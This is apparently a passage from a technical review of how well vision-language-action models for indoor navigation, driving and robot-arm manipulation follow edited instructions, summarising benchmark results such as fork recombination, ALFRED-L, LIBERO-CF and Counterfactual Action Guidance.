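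Instructions with numbered rooms can test whether agents count, which masking number words could not. In "walk along the corridor and turn into the second room on your left", for example, the route depends on the number. To succeed, the agent must stop within 3 metres of the right end point, and its path must match the correct route better than the routes to the other rooms. Wang and colleagues calculated that an agent that knows only that it should enter some room off the corridor would succeed 32% of the time, and one that also knows which side the room is on would succeed 41% of the time. HAMT and ScaleVLN score below 32%, so there is no sign that they count. There were only 78 such instructions, and NavGPT4v, which was expensive to run, attempted a random sample of about 130 instructions from the whole test.

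### Recombining routes that divide at a fork

Neither test suits a navigation VLA that moves in small steps through continuous space, and both replace the instruction's natural continuation with a short, simple command. In October 2026, Sun and colleagues instead recombined instructions from R2R-CE and RxR-CE, which kept the original human wording.

They looked for two routes in the same building that share a stretch and then leave a fork by different exits. Earlier annotations had divided the instructions into short pieces and matched each piece to part of the route, which let them cut both instructions at the fork. The prefix describes the route to the fork, and the suffix describes what comes next. In an invented example, one instruction is "Leave the bedroom and walk to the stairs" plus "turn left into the kitchen", and the other is "Go past the bathroom to the stairs" plus "climb them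 and stop at the top".

They replayed the first route up to the fork and tested the model with the first prefix followed by each suffix in turn. Then they did the same with the second route and the second prefix. At each fork they worked out the correct sequence of actions for each branch, up to four actions long, and kept only cases where the two sequences differ within that limit for every model. This left 3,252 contexts from 1,648 pairs of routes. Each context is one replayed approach to a fork, with two instructions and one reference action sequence per branch.

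This meets most of the conditions for a usable edit, since both branches exist and people wrote every word. The weak point is the join between prefix and suffix. Sun and colleagues selected the pairs from the annotations alone, and they acknowledge that some combinations may be ambiguous or read unnaturally. For example, a suffix may refer back to a sofa that only the other route passes.

To measure the response, they calculated how probable each branch's reference actions are under both instructions. Let $G$ be a reference sequence made up of $N$ action tokens $z_1,\dots,z_N$ (the units that the model outputs), $I$ the instruction and $H$ the replayed history. The mean negative log-likelihood is

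$$L(G\mid I)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log p\left(z_k\mid I,H,z_{<k}\right),$$

which is lower when the model finds the actions more probable. For branches $A$ and $B$, the likelihood differences are

$$d_A=L(G_A\mid I_B)-L(G_A\mid I_A),\qquad d_B=L(G_B\mid I_A)-L(G_B\mid I_B).$$

A positive $d_A$ means that the instruction for branch $A$ makes the actions for $A$ more probable than the instruction for $B$ does. If a model gives "left" a probability of 0.6 when the instruction says to go left and 0.3 when it says to go forward, $d$ for that action is log 2, or 0.69. Each difference compares the same actions under two instructions, so a fixed bias toward turning left at this fork cancels out. This gives the score a baseline, which Yang and colleagues' score lacks.

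The mean of the two differences, $\bar d$, can be positive even when one of them is negative. For example, if $d_A=1.0$ and $d_B=-0.2$, then $\bar d=0.4$, although the instruction for $B$ made the actions for $B$ less probable. Sun and colleagues therefore also report Both+, the percentage of contexts where both differences are positive.

| Model | Output | RxR-CE success | Same actions under both instructions | $\bar d$ | Rise in token probability | Both+ |
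|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uni-NaVid | several actions at once | 56.1% | 85.79% | 0.0127 | 1.3% | 29.15% |
| StreamVLN | several actions at once | 54.4% | 32.41% | 0.8360 | 131% | 80.38% |
| JanusVLN | one action at a time | 51.4% | 30.75% | 0.3643 | 44% | 72.88% |
| FutureNav | one action at a time | 54.5% | 25.49% | 0.4411 | 55% | 70.60% |

Exponentiating the log-probability difference gives the rise in token probability. For StreamVLN, $e^{0.8360}$ is 2.31, so the matching instruction makes each token of the correct actions about 131% more probable on average. This compounds across tokens, making a four-token sequence about 28 times as probable.

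StreamVLN and FutureNav have almost the same success rate on RxR-CE, but StreamVLN responds correctly to both instructions at 80% of forks and FutureNav at 71%. Uni-NaVid has the highest success rate of the four agents but is by far the least responsive to the change in instruction. In 86% of contexts, it produced the same actions whichever branch the instruction described. Its actions differed in the other 14%, but some of those differences may not be due to the instruction, because Uni-NaVid chooses its actions partly at random.

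Sun and colleagues compare Uni-NaVid's Both+ of 29.15% with 25%, the score expected if the signs of the two differences were independent coin flips, but they are probably not independent. Suppose a model only ever considers going left or going forward, so that any probability one gains, the other loses. If "left" is more probable under the instruction to go left than under the instruction to go forward, then "forward" must be more probable under the instruction to go forward. The two differences then always have the same sign, and a model that reacted to the wording at random would score 50%. Chance could also fall below 25%, for example if one of the instructions makes the model more inclined to stop, which lowers the probability of both branches. Uni-NaVid's score is therefore hard to distinguish from chance, while the other three models score well above even 50%. Testing two wordings of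 the instruction for the same branch would have measured the chance level directly.

Uni-NaVid's success fell by between 24% and 36% when Jiang and colleagues reworded its instructions, so it would be wrong to conclude that it ignores them. It may respond to a turn later than the reference does, after the test has ended, because the test covers only four forward steps of 0.25 metres, or one metre. It might also handle a replayed approach that it did not choose less well than StreamVLN does. Only full runs under both instructions would settle this.

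### Which forks and instructions produce a response

Sun and colleagues looked more closely at StreamVLN and found that it responded most strongly where one branch began with a left turn and the other with a right turn.

| First actions of the two branches | Contexts | Same actions under both instructions | $\bar d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 1,504 | 26.66% | 1.0135 |
| Forward or right | 508 | 33.07% | 0.8404 |
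| Forward or left | 486 | 37.24% | 0.7426 |

A bias towards going forward, like HAMT's, could weaken the response at the last two kinds of fork. The wording may also matter, because people usually name a turn but often describe going straight only by mentioning what lies ahead. Part of the gap in $\bar d$ could come from the averaging. A left turn and a right turn may differ for two or three consecutive actions, whereas a slight left may differ from straight ahead in only one, and the shared actions that follow lower the average.

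The response was weaker after a long prefix: $\bar d$ was 0.89 when the prefix had at most 47 tokens and 0.77 when it had at least 77. StreamVLN may be worse at tracking its position in a long text. But R2R's full instructions average only 29 words, so the long prefixes must come almost entirely from RxR, whose instructions and routes differ in other ways too.

Most of the contexts also come from routes in the models' training data. On 2,367 of these, StreamVLN gave the correct actions an average token probability of about 63% under the original instruction and 55% under a recombined one. On 385 contexts from unseen buildings, the figures were 56% and 53%. Sun and colleagues interpret this as a sign of overfitting to the original pairs. Overfitting could affect the main results, because StreamVLN may have trained on both routes through a fork and learned which actions go with which sentence.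 Both+ on the unseen buildings alone would better measure whether StreamVLN understands the instructions.

Their attention results are less convincing. Attention is how strongly the model weights each part of the image when it predicts an action. They selected the 25% of the image with the highest attention under each instruction, then divided the area shared by the two selections by the total area they cover. This ratio was 0.86 for Uni-NaVid, about 0.73 for JanusVLN and FutureNav, and 0.60 for StreamVLN, so StreamVLN, the model with the strongest response, also shifted its attention the most.

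Sun and colleagues report that StreamVLN's attention differs most at the step where the two correct sequences first diverge, but this holds only for the 754 contexts where they diverge at the second, third or fourth action. In the other 2,498, which diverge immediately, the largest difference comes at the third action. The difference varies little between steps in every group (from 0.57 to 0.59 in the largest group). As they acknowledge, a shift in attention doesn't show that the model attended to anything relevant to the branch, or that what it attended to caused the action.

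### Comparing action chunks with single actions

Another problem with comparing StreamVLN and FutureNav is that they were given different versions of the test. StreamVLN and Uni-NaVid output a chunk of several actions from one set of images, so their $\bar d$ depends only on predictions made at the fork. JanusVLN and FutureNav output one action, carry it out, and then take in a new image. To score their second action, Sun and colleagues first moved them through the first reference action, so the second prediction used a new image.

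Suppose the reference is to turn left twice and then go forward. By the second action, a single-step model has already turned partway, and its current view shows the left-hand corridor. It may well continue in that direction whatever the instruction says, which would shrink the likelihood difference for that action towards zero. A chunk model also receives the earlier correct actions, which hint at the direction, but it never receives the new view. The score could therefore underrate single-step models, which may explain some of the gap between 80.38% and 70.60%.

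Letting the model produce actions freely has the opposite bias. When a single-step model's first action changes, its later observations change too, which can alter the next three actions. This may be why JanusVLN and FutureNav changed their sequences more often than StreamVLN, even though their likelihood gains were smaller. Sun and colleagues suggest another explanation, that these models favor one branch less strongly, so a small shift in probability is enough to change the action.

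To help interpret the changed sequences, they also ran a comparison in which the model arrived by the other route, with that route's prefix, but the suffix and the correct actions stayed the same. Ideally, this should not change the model's behavior.

| Model | Actions change with a different suffix | Actions change with a different approach and prefix |
|---|---|---|
| StreamVLN | 68% | 49% |
| JanusVLN | 69% | 75% |
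| FutureNav | 75% | 72% |

Changing how JanusVLN arrived at the fork changed its actions more often than changing the instruction about where to go next. Counting changed sequences is therefore almost useless for the two single-step models, even though their likelihood scores show that they do respond to the instruction.

The fairest comparison across the two designs would use only the first action, when every model is still at the fork. The branches already differ there in 77% of contexts. Until someone publishes that, it is safer to compare models of the same design. Uni-NaVid and StreamVLN both output chunks, and the one with the higher success rate has much the lower Both+, so the finding that success does not guarantee a strong response at forks doesn't depend on mixing the two. (Even then, the models' steps and turns differ in size, so four actions take them different distances.)

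### The same test at road junctions

Martinez-Sanchez and Greer (2026), in *Instructions Before Actions*, applied the design to VLAs that drive cars, and their score subtracts the baseline explicitly. They recorded a human driver at 321 approaches to real junctions, then froze the recording 15, 5 and 0 metres before the stop line. At each point they asked the model for every legal manoeuvre, and also ran it with no instruction. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the predicted path makes the requested manoeuvre, counting only requests that differ from what the driver did. The gain is

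$$\text{Gain}=100\left(\text{Acc}_{\text{instruction}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{no instruction}}\right),$$

with both accuracies judged against the same requests. These are the results at 15 metres.

| Model | Accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Impromptu VLA | 29% | 0 points |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 31% | +2 points |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | 32% | +8 points |
| Alpamayo 2 Super, after further training | 55% | +31 points |
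| Qwen-Drive, given a sentence | 43% | +19 points |
| Qwen-Drive, given a sentence and a command code | 78% | +54 points |

Impromptu VLA's developers never trained it to follow instructions, yet it scores 29%, probably because it keeps going straight when the instruction is to go straight. Without the baseline, it would seem to follow instructions about as well as Alpamayo 2 Super. Qwen-Drive can predict the requested manoeuvre in 78% of cases when it receives a code for the direction along with the sentence, so its lower accuracy with the sentence alone comes largely from how it uses the sentence rather than from its driving ability.

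As in the fork test, the models predict between 3 and 6.4 seconds ahead, and a short prediction may end before the turn begins. The recorded approach also affects the gain. At the stop line, the further-trained Alpamayo 2 Super had a gain of only 3 points, which rose to 15 when Martinez-Sanchez and Greer replaced its history with that of a parked car. A driver who is about to turn has often slowed down or begun to steer, and the model may be continuing that movement against the new instruction. But the same change cut Qwen-Drive's gain with the command code from 86 points to 15, perhaps because a motionless history was unfamiliar to it. The parked condition changes both the images and the record of movement, so it can't show which was responsible.

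*Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) lets the car drive on from the decision point. Most of its tests take place in CARLA, a driving simulator, where two runs start from the same state with different instructions. Both instructions are feasible, but the car cannot follow both at once, as with turning left and going straight. The pair counts as a success only if both runs succeed. For 93.2% of the successful runs by the main systems tested in CARLA, the run with the other instruction did not succeed.

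That figure includes cars that tried to obey but failed on the way, which testing at a frozen moment would have shown separately. However, in most of the failed pairs that had one success, You and colleagues found that the model repeated a single preferred behaviour. Alpamayo 1.5, which gained 2 points at real junctions, did no better when it could drive on. In road scenes reconstructed from real recordings, it had a perfect safety score but completed none of the pairs.

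## Changing the order of steps and the objects in household tasks

Testing an edit to the order of steps takes more than one decision point, because the edit changes several decisions. The edit can keep all the same words, as when "Put the apple on the tray and then the banana" becomes "Put the banana on the tray and then the apple". An agent has to use the order of the nouns to pass this test. If it only matches nouns to objects, it has no reason to behave differently, because both sentences contain the same nouns.

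Following either instruction leaves two pieces of fruit on a tray, so a success rate based on the final state would not show whether the robot followed the order it was given. The experimenter has to record which object the robot moved first.

The steps of many household tasks also can't be reordered. For example, a robot can't rinse a knife before picking it up. Steps can be reversed only if they don't depend on each other, such as moving two objects to the same tray.

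### Seven task structures

Akula, Gella and colleagues (2022) point out in *ALFRED-L* that every demonstration in ALFRED follows one of only seven task structures, or sequences of subgoals. To clean something, for example, the agent walks to the object, picks it up, walks to the sink, rinses it, walks to the destination and puts it down. The agent typically alternates between walking and handling objects, and every task ends with handling an object.

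A model can learn these sequences from the demonstrations instead of reading them in the instructions. If the goal sentence mentions a clean knife, the usual sequence is knife, sink, counter, and the images show where the sink is. The model can then work out what comes next without the step-by-step instructions.

Akula and colleagues tested six models from 2020 and 2021. Seq2Seq is the original ALFRED baseline, MOCA separates choosing an action from marking an object, and HiTuT predicts subgoals explicitly so it can backtrack after a failure. The other three are versions of the Episodic Transformer (ET): the standard model, one without language pretraining, and one trained on additional synthetic demonstrations.

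During the test, they first deleted all directional and spatial expressions from both the goal sentence and the steps. By their count, these make up 81% of the words. One instruction became "Walk turn stop toilet". In a separate experiment, they retrained the models with only the goal sentence. The table gives success rates in rooms the models had seen in training.

| Model | Full instruction | Spatial words deleted | Goal sentence only |
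|---|---|---|---|
| ET | 31.5% | 20.3% | 31.1% |
| ET without language pretraining | 26.2% | 17.9% | 25.8% |
| ET with synthetic demonstrations | 44.7% | 35.2% | 44.1% |
| HiTuT | 25.2% | 17.6% | 24.1% |
| MOCA | 19.1% | 15.2% | 18.7% |
| Seq2Seq | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.6% |

No model lost more than 1.1 points without the steps. Because the models were retrained, this shows how well a model can do without the steps, as in Schumann and Riezler's experiment. Still, the models failed more than half of the tasks even in familiar rooms, so there were many tasks where the steps could have helped.

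The result for spatial words is harder to interpret. Deleting them reduced success by between a fifth and about a third in five of the models, which Akula and colleagues consider a smaller drop than expected. But they ran no control that deleted the same number of other words, and the remaining text was barely grammatical.

In most failures, the agent tried to pick up or put down an object when it should have been walking. Deleting the spatial words made this error more common. A model might well make this error if it had learned to expect an object after every walk.

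### What ALFRED-L changed

Akula and colleagues edited ALFRED's validation tasks in three ways to break the usual sequence of steps. The navigation-only version removes the steps that involve handling objects. The other two keep the whole task and then send the agent back to one or more places it has already visited. One of their examples, slightly shortened here, has the goal sentence "Clean a knife and put it back onto the counter."

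| Original steps | Navigation only | One return | Several returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the coffee maker, then the dishwasher | kept | kept | kept |
| Pick up the knife | removed | kept | kept |
| Turn around and go to the sink | kept | kept | kept |
| Rinse the knife and pick it up again | removed | kept | kept |
| Turn around and face the dishwasher | kept | kept | kept |
| Put the knife on the plate | removed | kept | kept |
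| – | – | Walk back to the sink | Walk back to the sink |
| – | – | – | Move to the dishwasher |

These edits change the sequence by removing the manipulation steps or by adding places to return to at the end, but none of them swaps two steps. The set has 1,641 navigation-only instructions, 1,219 with one return, and 466 with several returns. The success rates below are percentages, with familiar rooms first and new rooms second.

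| Version of the task | ET | ET without language pretraining | ET with synthetic demonstrations | HiTuT | MOCA | Seq2Seq |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.5 / 2.7 | 26.2 / 2.1 | 44.7 / 6.5 | 25.2 / 12.4 | 19.1 / 3.7 | 3.7 / 0.0 |
| Navigation only | 39.9 / 11.2 | 38.1 / 8.7 | 51.3 / 19.6 | 35.6 / 20.2 | 20.6 / 4.5 | 3.9 / 0.0 |
| One return | 2.6 / 0.5 | 2.1 / 0.5 | 9.2 / 2.3 | 2.4 / 2.0 | 0.5 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
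| Several returns | 2.1 / 0.0 | 1.8 / 0.0 | 7.8 / 1.9 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

For navigation only, an agent passes if it finishes within 1.25 metres of the destination, whatever it does on the way. An agent that ignored the edit and cleaned the knife anyway could finish in the same place and pass, so the higher scores do not mean that the models adapted to the edit. Akula and colleagues say the scores are higher because the agent no longer has to mark objects correctly.

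Adding a single return to the instruction reduced every model's success rate by at least 79% in familiar rooms. To pass, the agent had to complete the original task and then finish within 1.25 metres of the added destination. When Akula and colleagues tightened this limit to 0.5 metres, every model scored zero. They conclude that the few successes at the 1.25-metre limit occurred when the added destination was already close to where the original task ended. So there is no good evidence that any model walked back in response to the instruction.

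This also weakens Akula and colleagues' conclusion that extra demonstrations help a model use language. They infer this because ET with synthetic demonstrations kept 21% of its familiar-room success after one return was added, while standard ET kept 8%. The extra demonstrations clearly improved performance on the original tasks. But the score of the model trained with them also fell to zero at 0.5 metres, so it may not have learned to follow the added step.

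The failure also doesn't prove that the models ignore order. In training, every task ended when the agent had finished with the last object, so a model could read all the steps in the right order and still stop at that point. The goal sentence, which apparently stayed the same, doesn't mention a return either.

### Whether models attend to the current step

In *Are you doing what I say?*, Chiang, Yeh and colleagues (2021) had already examined the internals of two of these models to test whether they tracked the current step of the instructions. ALFRED's demonstrations record which step each action belongs to. The boundary adherence score is how often the word the model weights most heavily comes from the same step as the action. The researchers calculated it from the model's attention and, separately, from how strongly each word affects the training loss for the next action.

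They then added a "program counter" to MOCA, named after the part of a processor that tracks the current instruction. The counter $c$ starts at 0 and rises by up to 1 with each action. If a word belongs to step $p$, the model multiplies its attention to that word by

$$m=\exp(-\lambda\,|p-c|),$$

where $\lambda$ is a strictness that the model learns. With $\lambda=1$, words in the current step keep their full weight, and words one step away keep 37% of it. An additional training loss teaches the counter to match the demonstration. In one variant, Chiang and colleagues supplied the correct count directly. The table uses the attention version of the score.

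| Model | Score, familiar rooms | Score, new rooms | Success, familiar rooms | Success, new rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even attention to all words | 0.29 | 0.33 | – | – |
| Seq2Seq | 0.59 | 0.35 | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| MOCA | 0.45 | 0.44 | 19.2% | 3.8% |
| MOCA with counter | 0.43 | 0.42 | 16.6% | 1.7% |
| MOCA with counter and extra loss | 0.78 | 0.72 | 19.5% | 3.9% |
| MOCA with correct count supplied | 0.99 | 0.99 | 6.2% | 0.5% |

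In new rooms, Seq2Seq scores barely above chance, and MOCA does too by the second method (0.35). This fits Akula and colleagues' claim that the models make little use of the steps. But keeping the right place in the text does not reliably lead to success. MOCA succeeds five times as often as Seq2Seq in familiar rooms despite its lower score, and supplying the correct count cuts its success by two-thirds. Chiang and colleagues suspect that the model needs information from neighbouring steps. For instance, an agent walking to a counter may stop in a better place if it also has the next step, which is to pick up a knife.

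They present the counter with the extra loss as an improvement over MOCA, but the gain over the published figures is only 0.3 points in familiar rooms and 0.1 in new ones. A high score also doesn't rule out the shortcut, because the tasks follow so few structures that a model could learn to move its attention forward at the usual pace without using the content of the steps.

One of their comparisons conflicts with Akula and colleagues' results. They list a model given only the goal sentence as completing 0.1% of tasks in familiar rooms, against 3.7% for Seq2Seq given the goal and the steps. Akula and colleagues report 3.6% for Seq2Seq given only the goal, so it is unclear whether this weak model benefits from the steps.

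### Reversing the order on a robot arm

In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested a true reversal on a physical robot arm. They fine-tuned π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, on 20 demonstrations of putting an apple and then a banana on a tray, one demonstration of the reverse order, and one with the apple alone. They ran each instruction ten times, varying the objects' positions. The table shows the number of runs in which the robot attempted each sequence, with the number completed in brackets.

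| Instruction | Apple, then banana | Banana, then apple | Apple only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, then banana | 10 (9) | 0 | 0 |
| Banana, then apple | 4 (4) | 6 (5) | 0 |
| Apple only | 8 (8) | 0 | 2 (2) |

Reversing the instruction changed the robot's behaviour. The robot started with the banana in six of ten runs, compared with none of ten under the original instruction. A difference that large would arise by chance only about once in 100 experiments. But in the other four runs, the robot kept to the order it had practised most. Both fruits ended up on the tray in nine of ten runs under either instruction, so a test of the final state would have found no difference.

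Like ALFRED-L's edits, the apple-only instruction changes where the task ends. π0.5 carried on to the banana in eight of ten runs, so it had more trouble stopping early than changing the order.

Fang and colleagues also tried a method that amplifies the effect of the instruction on the predicted movement. Correct runs for the apple alone rose from two to seven. They write that success improved for every long task, but by their own counts, completed runs fell from nine to eight in the original order and from five to four in the reversed order. Attempts at the reversed order rose from six to seven.

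A related test in simulation gave much worse results. In *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), three VLAs learned to pack a burger and then fries, and a burger and then a drink. The test instruction was to pack fries and then a drink, a sequence that was not in the demonstrations.

| Model | Burger, then fries | Burger, then drink | Fries, then drink |
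|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 60% | 45% | 5% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 75% | 40% | 15% |
| Being-H0.5 | 65% | 40% | 0% |

The models tended to reach for the burger, which was the first step in all their training. The new instruction doesn't ask for a burger, so this is not a mistake about order, and even an agent that only matched nouns would have avoided it. The experiment therefore shows how strong a habitual first move can be, but it doesn't test order separately from the choice of object.

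The same models also tracked their progress by what was left on the table. Every training episode began with two burgers, and the fries came next once one burger was left. When an episode began with only one burger and the instruction stayed the same, the models skipped the burger and started with the fries.

### Reading the order and remembering it

A robot can also get the order wrong because it doesn't keep track of which steps it has completed. In *CronusVLA* (2025), a robot had to press red, yellow and green buttons in sequence. OpenVLA, which receives only the current image, pressed them in the wrong order and pressed the same button repeatedly. The scene looks much the same before and after a press, so even a model that interpreted the instruction correctly could not determine from one image which button was next. *SeqVLA* (2025) describes the same problem with food containers that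 look alike at different stages of filling, and adds a component that estimates when each subtask is complete.

The robot has nothing to remember yet when it reaches for its first object. Fang and colleagues' four runs that began with the apple were already wrong at that point, so poor memory can't explain those errors.

*APT* (Xu, Zhu et al., 2026) compared separate instructions with a combined one. The robot had two tasks: to put items in a storage box and close it, and to place an object on a plate or other container. π0.5 completed each task more than 80% of the time. It also did well when the two instructions came one after the other, with each order used in half the trials. But when a single prompt contained both tasks, it nearly always failed, typically by trying to put everything in the box. When instructions come separately, the robot can follow them as they arrive and doesn't have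 to work out the order from the text. The paper's own model, which learned to move from images before it learned from instructions, handled the combined prompt much better.

### Little evidence from navigation

Order appears to be the least tested of the four elements. Fang and colleagues reversed the order with one model and one pair of fruits, using ten runs per instruction, and there seems to be no published equivalent for a current navigation agent. Peng and colleagues edited directions, removed route descriptions and paraphrased instructions, but did not change the order of steps.

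Some navigation benchmarks include instructions that depend on order. *NavSpace* (2025) has instructions such as turning left at the third door, which require counting and ordering along a hallway. It counts a run as successful if the agent stops within 3 metres of the target, so an agent can visit landmarks in the wrong order and still succeed. *SleepWalk* (2026) includes simple ordered goals among its medium-difficulty tasks and lists losing the order as a typical failure. Such tasks can show that an agent went wrong, but success is ambiguous unless the agent is also tested in the same scene with the order reversed. An agent told to visit the sofa and then the table may go to the sofa first because it is closer.

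## Naming a different object to a robot arm

It is much easier to see which instruction a robot arm followed. The objects sit together on one table, usually all within the arm's reach, and a simulator records which one the gripper touches and which it lifts. The experimenter leaves the scene as it is, changes the instruction to name another visible object or another place to put the original one, and lets the policy (the trained model that controls the arm) run to the end.

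The object an arm reaches for shows whether it responded to the instruction, and the lift shows how well it grips. A success rate doesn't separate the two. If the instruction asks for a bottle, an arm that goes to the bottle but drops it gets the same score as an arm that ignores the word and lifts a bowl.

An experimenter can also give instructions that have no valid target. Suppose there is a bowl, a bottle and a plate on the table.

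| Instruction | What the arm should do |
|---|---|
| "Pick up the bowl" | lift the bowl |
| "Pick up the bottle" | lift the bottle |
| "Pick up the object" | lift any of the three, or wait for a clearer request |
| no text at all | stay still |
| "Pick up the banana" | stay still |

Comparing the bowl with the bottle tests whether the instruction determines which object the arm picks up. The empty instruction and the missing banana test whether the instruction also determines if the arm picks up anything.

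### Success with no instruction

Before trying new instructions, Fang and colleagues removed the instruction from the standard LIBERO tasks. They tested three VLAs, each fine-tuned on LIBERO by its developers: OpenVLA-OFT (OpenVLA with a revised fine-tuning method), π0 and its successor π0.5. The table shows success rates in percent. "Long" is a suite of ten longer tasks.

| Model | With instructions, average | None: Spatial | None: Object | None: Goal | None: Long | None: average |
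|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 83.2 | 98.2 | 10.0 | 85.0 | 69.1 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 28.0 | 26.8 | 3.4 | 15.6 | 18.5 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 68.2 | 56.6 | 10.2 | 71.6 | 51.7 |

OpenVLA-OFT completes the LIBERO-Object tasks equally well with and without instructions, so the images must be enough to identify each task. LIBERO-Goal is the exception because its ten tasks share one layout. An arm that always carried out the same task there would score 10%, almost exactly what OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 score.

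If a model often succeeds without an instruction, it didn't need one. Low success is harder to interpret, because an empty instruction may be unfamiliar input, like the blanks in the masking studies. π0's fall to 18.5% success therefore doesn't prove that it follows instructions closely.

### A new instruction in a familiar scene

Fang and colleagues then built LIBERO-CF, a set of 50 tasks that pair LIBERO's scene layouts with new instructions the arm could carry out. Fifteen tasks involve objects that were only background in training, ten name a different object to handle, ten are longer tasks with new targets, and fifteen involve objects that were absent from the fine-tuning data. Those last objects had to be added to the scenes, so in those fifteen tasks the image changes as well as the instruction. Each model ran each task 50 times.

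They recorded how often the gripper touched the object named in the instruction and how often the arm completed the task. They recorded the same two measures for the task the model had practised in that scene. They also tested X-VLA, a smaller model. The results are percentages, averaged over the four groups of tasks.

| Model | Touched the named object | Completed the new task | Touched the familiar task's object | Completed the familiar task |
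|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 0.4 | 83.6 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 28.8 | 9.6 | 63.0 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 | 13.2 | 65.6 | 60.9 |
| X-VLA | 37.3 | 13.8 | 56.1 | 39.3 |

The last two columns show that π0.5 competently completes the wrong routine in 61% of runs and OpenVLA-OFT does so in 79%, so clumsiness with new tasks does not explain these failures.

Success rates differ widely between the groups. X-VLA completes 47.6% of the long tasks but between 0% and 4.4% in the other groups, so most of its 13.8% average comes from the long tasks. When the instruction names a former background object, π0 touches it in 71% of runs and π0.5 in 39%, although π0.5 has the higher success rate on standard LIBERO.

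Fang and colleagues also mapped where π0.5 closed its gripper over 50 trials. Under the practised instruction, the grasps clustered tightly around the familiar object. Under a new instruction, they spread between the named object and the familiar one, and with no instruction they were mainly around the familiar one. The new instruction therefore had some effect, but the arm often still went to the familiar object.

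### Amplifying the instruction

If the instruction pushes the arm in the right direction but too weakly, one remedy is to exaggerate the push. Fang and colleagues call their method Counterfactual Action Guidance. It computes one movement with the instruction, $a_{\text{cond}}$, and one without it, $a_{\text{uncond}}$, and then extends the difference between them:

$$a_{\text{CAG}}=a_{\text{uncond}}+\omega\,(a_{\text{cond}}-a_{\text{uncond}}).$$

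Setting $\omega=1$ gives the ordinary policy. Suppose that without an instruction the gripper would move 10 cm left, towards a familiar bowl, and that when told to fetch a bottle on the right, it would still move 4 cm left. With $\omega=1.5$ it moves 10 + 1.5 × (4 − 10), or 1 cm left, and with $\omega=3$ it moves 8 cm right. They used 1.5 for most models and 3 for OpenVLA-OFT, which depended most on the images.

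The movement without an instruction can come from running the same model without text, which needs no extra training, or from a second model trained on the same demonstrations without text. The second model worked better for most of the VLAs. With it, the share of runs in which π0.5 touched the named object rose from 30.8% to 46.3%, and the share in which it completed the new task rose from 13.2% to 21.7%. Running the same model without text raised these shares to 40.5% and 16.8%.

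Guidance stopped the arm from completing the wrong, familiar task much more often than it got the arm to complete the new one. With the second model, π0.5 completed the familiar task 24.7 points less often but the new task only 8.5 points more often. For OpenVLA-OFT, the changes were 37.6 points and 1.7 points. Many runs that used to end with the wrong task completed now ended with neither task completed. This may be partly because too much guidance makes the arm less accurate. The training-free version didn't reduce wrong behaviour in every model. X-VLA completed the familiar task in 42.6% of runs with it, up from 39.3% without it.

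Developers of image generators, which use a similar kind of guidance, usually train a single model with the text randomly removed from some examples. When π0.5 was trained this way, it touched the named object in only 9.5% of runs on the tasks with former background objects, even with guidance. Fang and colleagues suggest that removing text in training weakened the effect of the instruction. In LIBERO, the examples without text also train the model to choose a task from the image alone.

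### Six scenes with a real arm

Fang and colleagues also tested π0.5 on a real arm in six scenes. As with the apple and banana, they used 20 demonstrations of one task and one of each alternative, and ran each instruction ten times. The Rubik's Cube and the basketball had no demonstrations. The table counts only the two instructions with fewer demonstrations in each scene, so each row covers 20 runs. The familiar task comes first in each description.

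| Scene | Went for the named target | Went for the familiar one | Went elsewhere or nowhere | Completed the request | With guidance: named target / completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coke, Sprite or Fanta can | 19 | 1 | 0 | 12 | 20 / 15 |
| Tape, mustard or Pringles | 14 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 20 / 10 |
| Middle, left or right of three identical cups | 5 | 15 | 0 | 4 | 7 / 7 |
| Identical corn cans on the table, on a plate or in a bowl | 13 | 0 | 7 | 10 | 13 / 13 |
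| Stack a cup, or put it on a plate or in a basket | 17 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 19 / 13 |
| Cup, Rubik's Cube or basketball | 13 | 4 | 3 | 11 | 17 / 15 |

In total, π0.5 went for the named target in 81 of 120 runs, much more often than in simulation. It went for the familiar target in 24 of the other 39, so habit explains most but not all of the errors. When asked for the corn can on the plate or in the bowl, π0.5 never took the familiar one from the table, and in all seven of its mistakes it confused the plate with the bowl. Fang and colleagues attribute four of the five failures on the Rubik's Cube to the same problem as the other errors, but in three of those four the arm picked up the basketball, which was as new to it as the cube.

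Guidance raised the number of correct choices from 81 to 96 and completed tasks from 46 to 73. The published average gains, 9.4 and 17.2 points, include the familiar instructions, where there was less room to improve. Completed tasks rose by more than correct choices, so guidance must have done more than correct the choice of target. For the cup that had to go on a plate or in a basket, correct choices rose only from 17 to 19, while completions rose from 4 to 13. Some of this may be luck, because there were so few runs per instruction.

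### Choosing an object and deciding to grasp

In most LIBERO suites, a policy practises one task per scene, so it can easily learn to perform that task regardless of the instruction. For *InstructMove*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) built simulated training and test scenes in which several objects are equally feasible to pick up and only the instruction identifies the right one. In their object-naming task, the target appears among five objects of other categories.

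π0.5 was fine-tuned on demonstrations from such scenes, including 100 of the object-naming task, and then tested in 100 new scenes with five different instructions in each. The arm counts as reaching an object when its gripper comes within a set distance of it, and as lifting the object when it grasps and raises it.

| Instruction | What counts | Reach | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | the named object | 0.74 | 0.48 |
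| Another visible object | the newly named object | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| "Object" | any object | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Empty | any object | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| An object that isn't there | any object | 0.99 | 0.66 |

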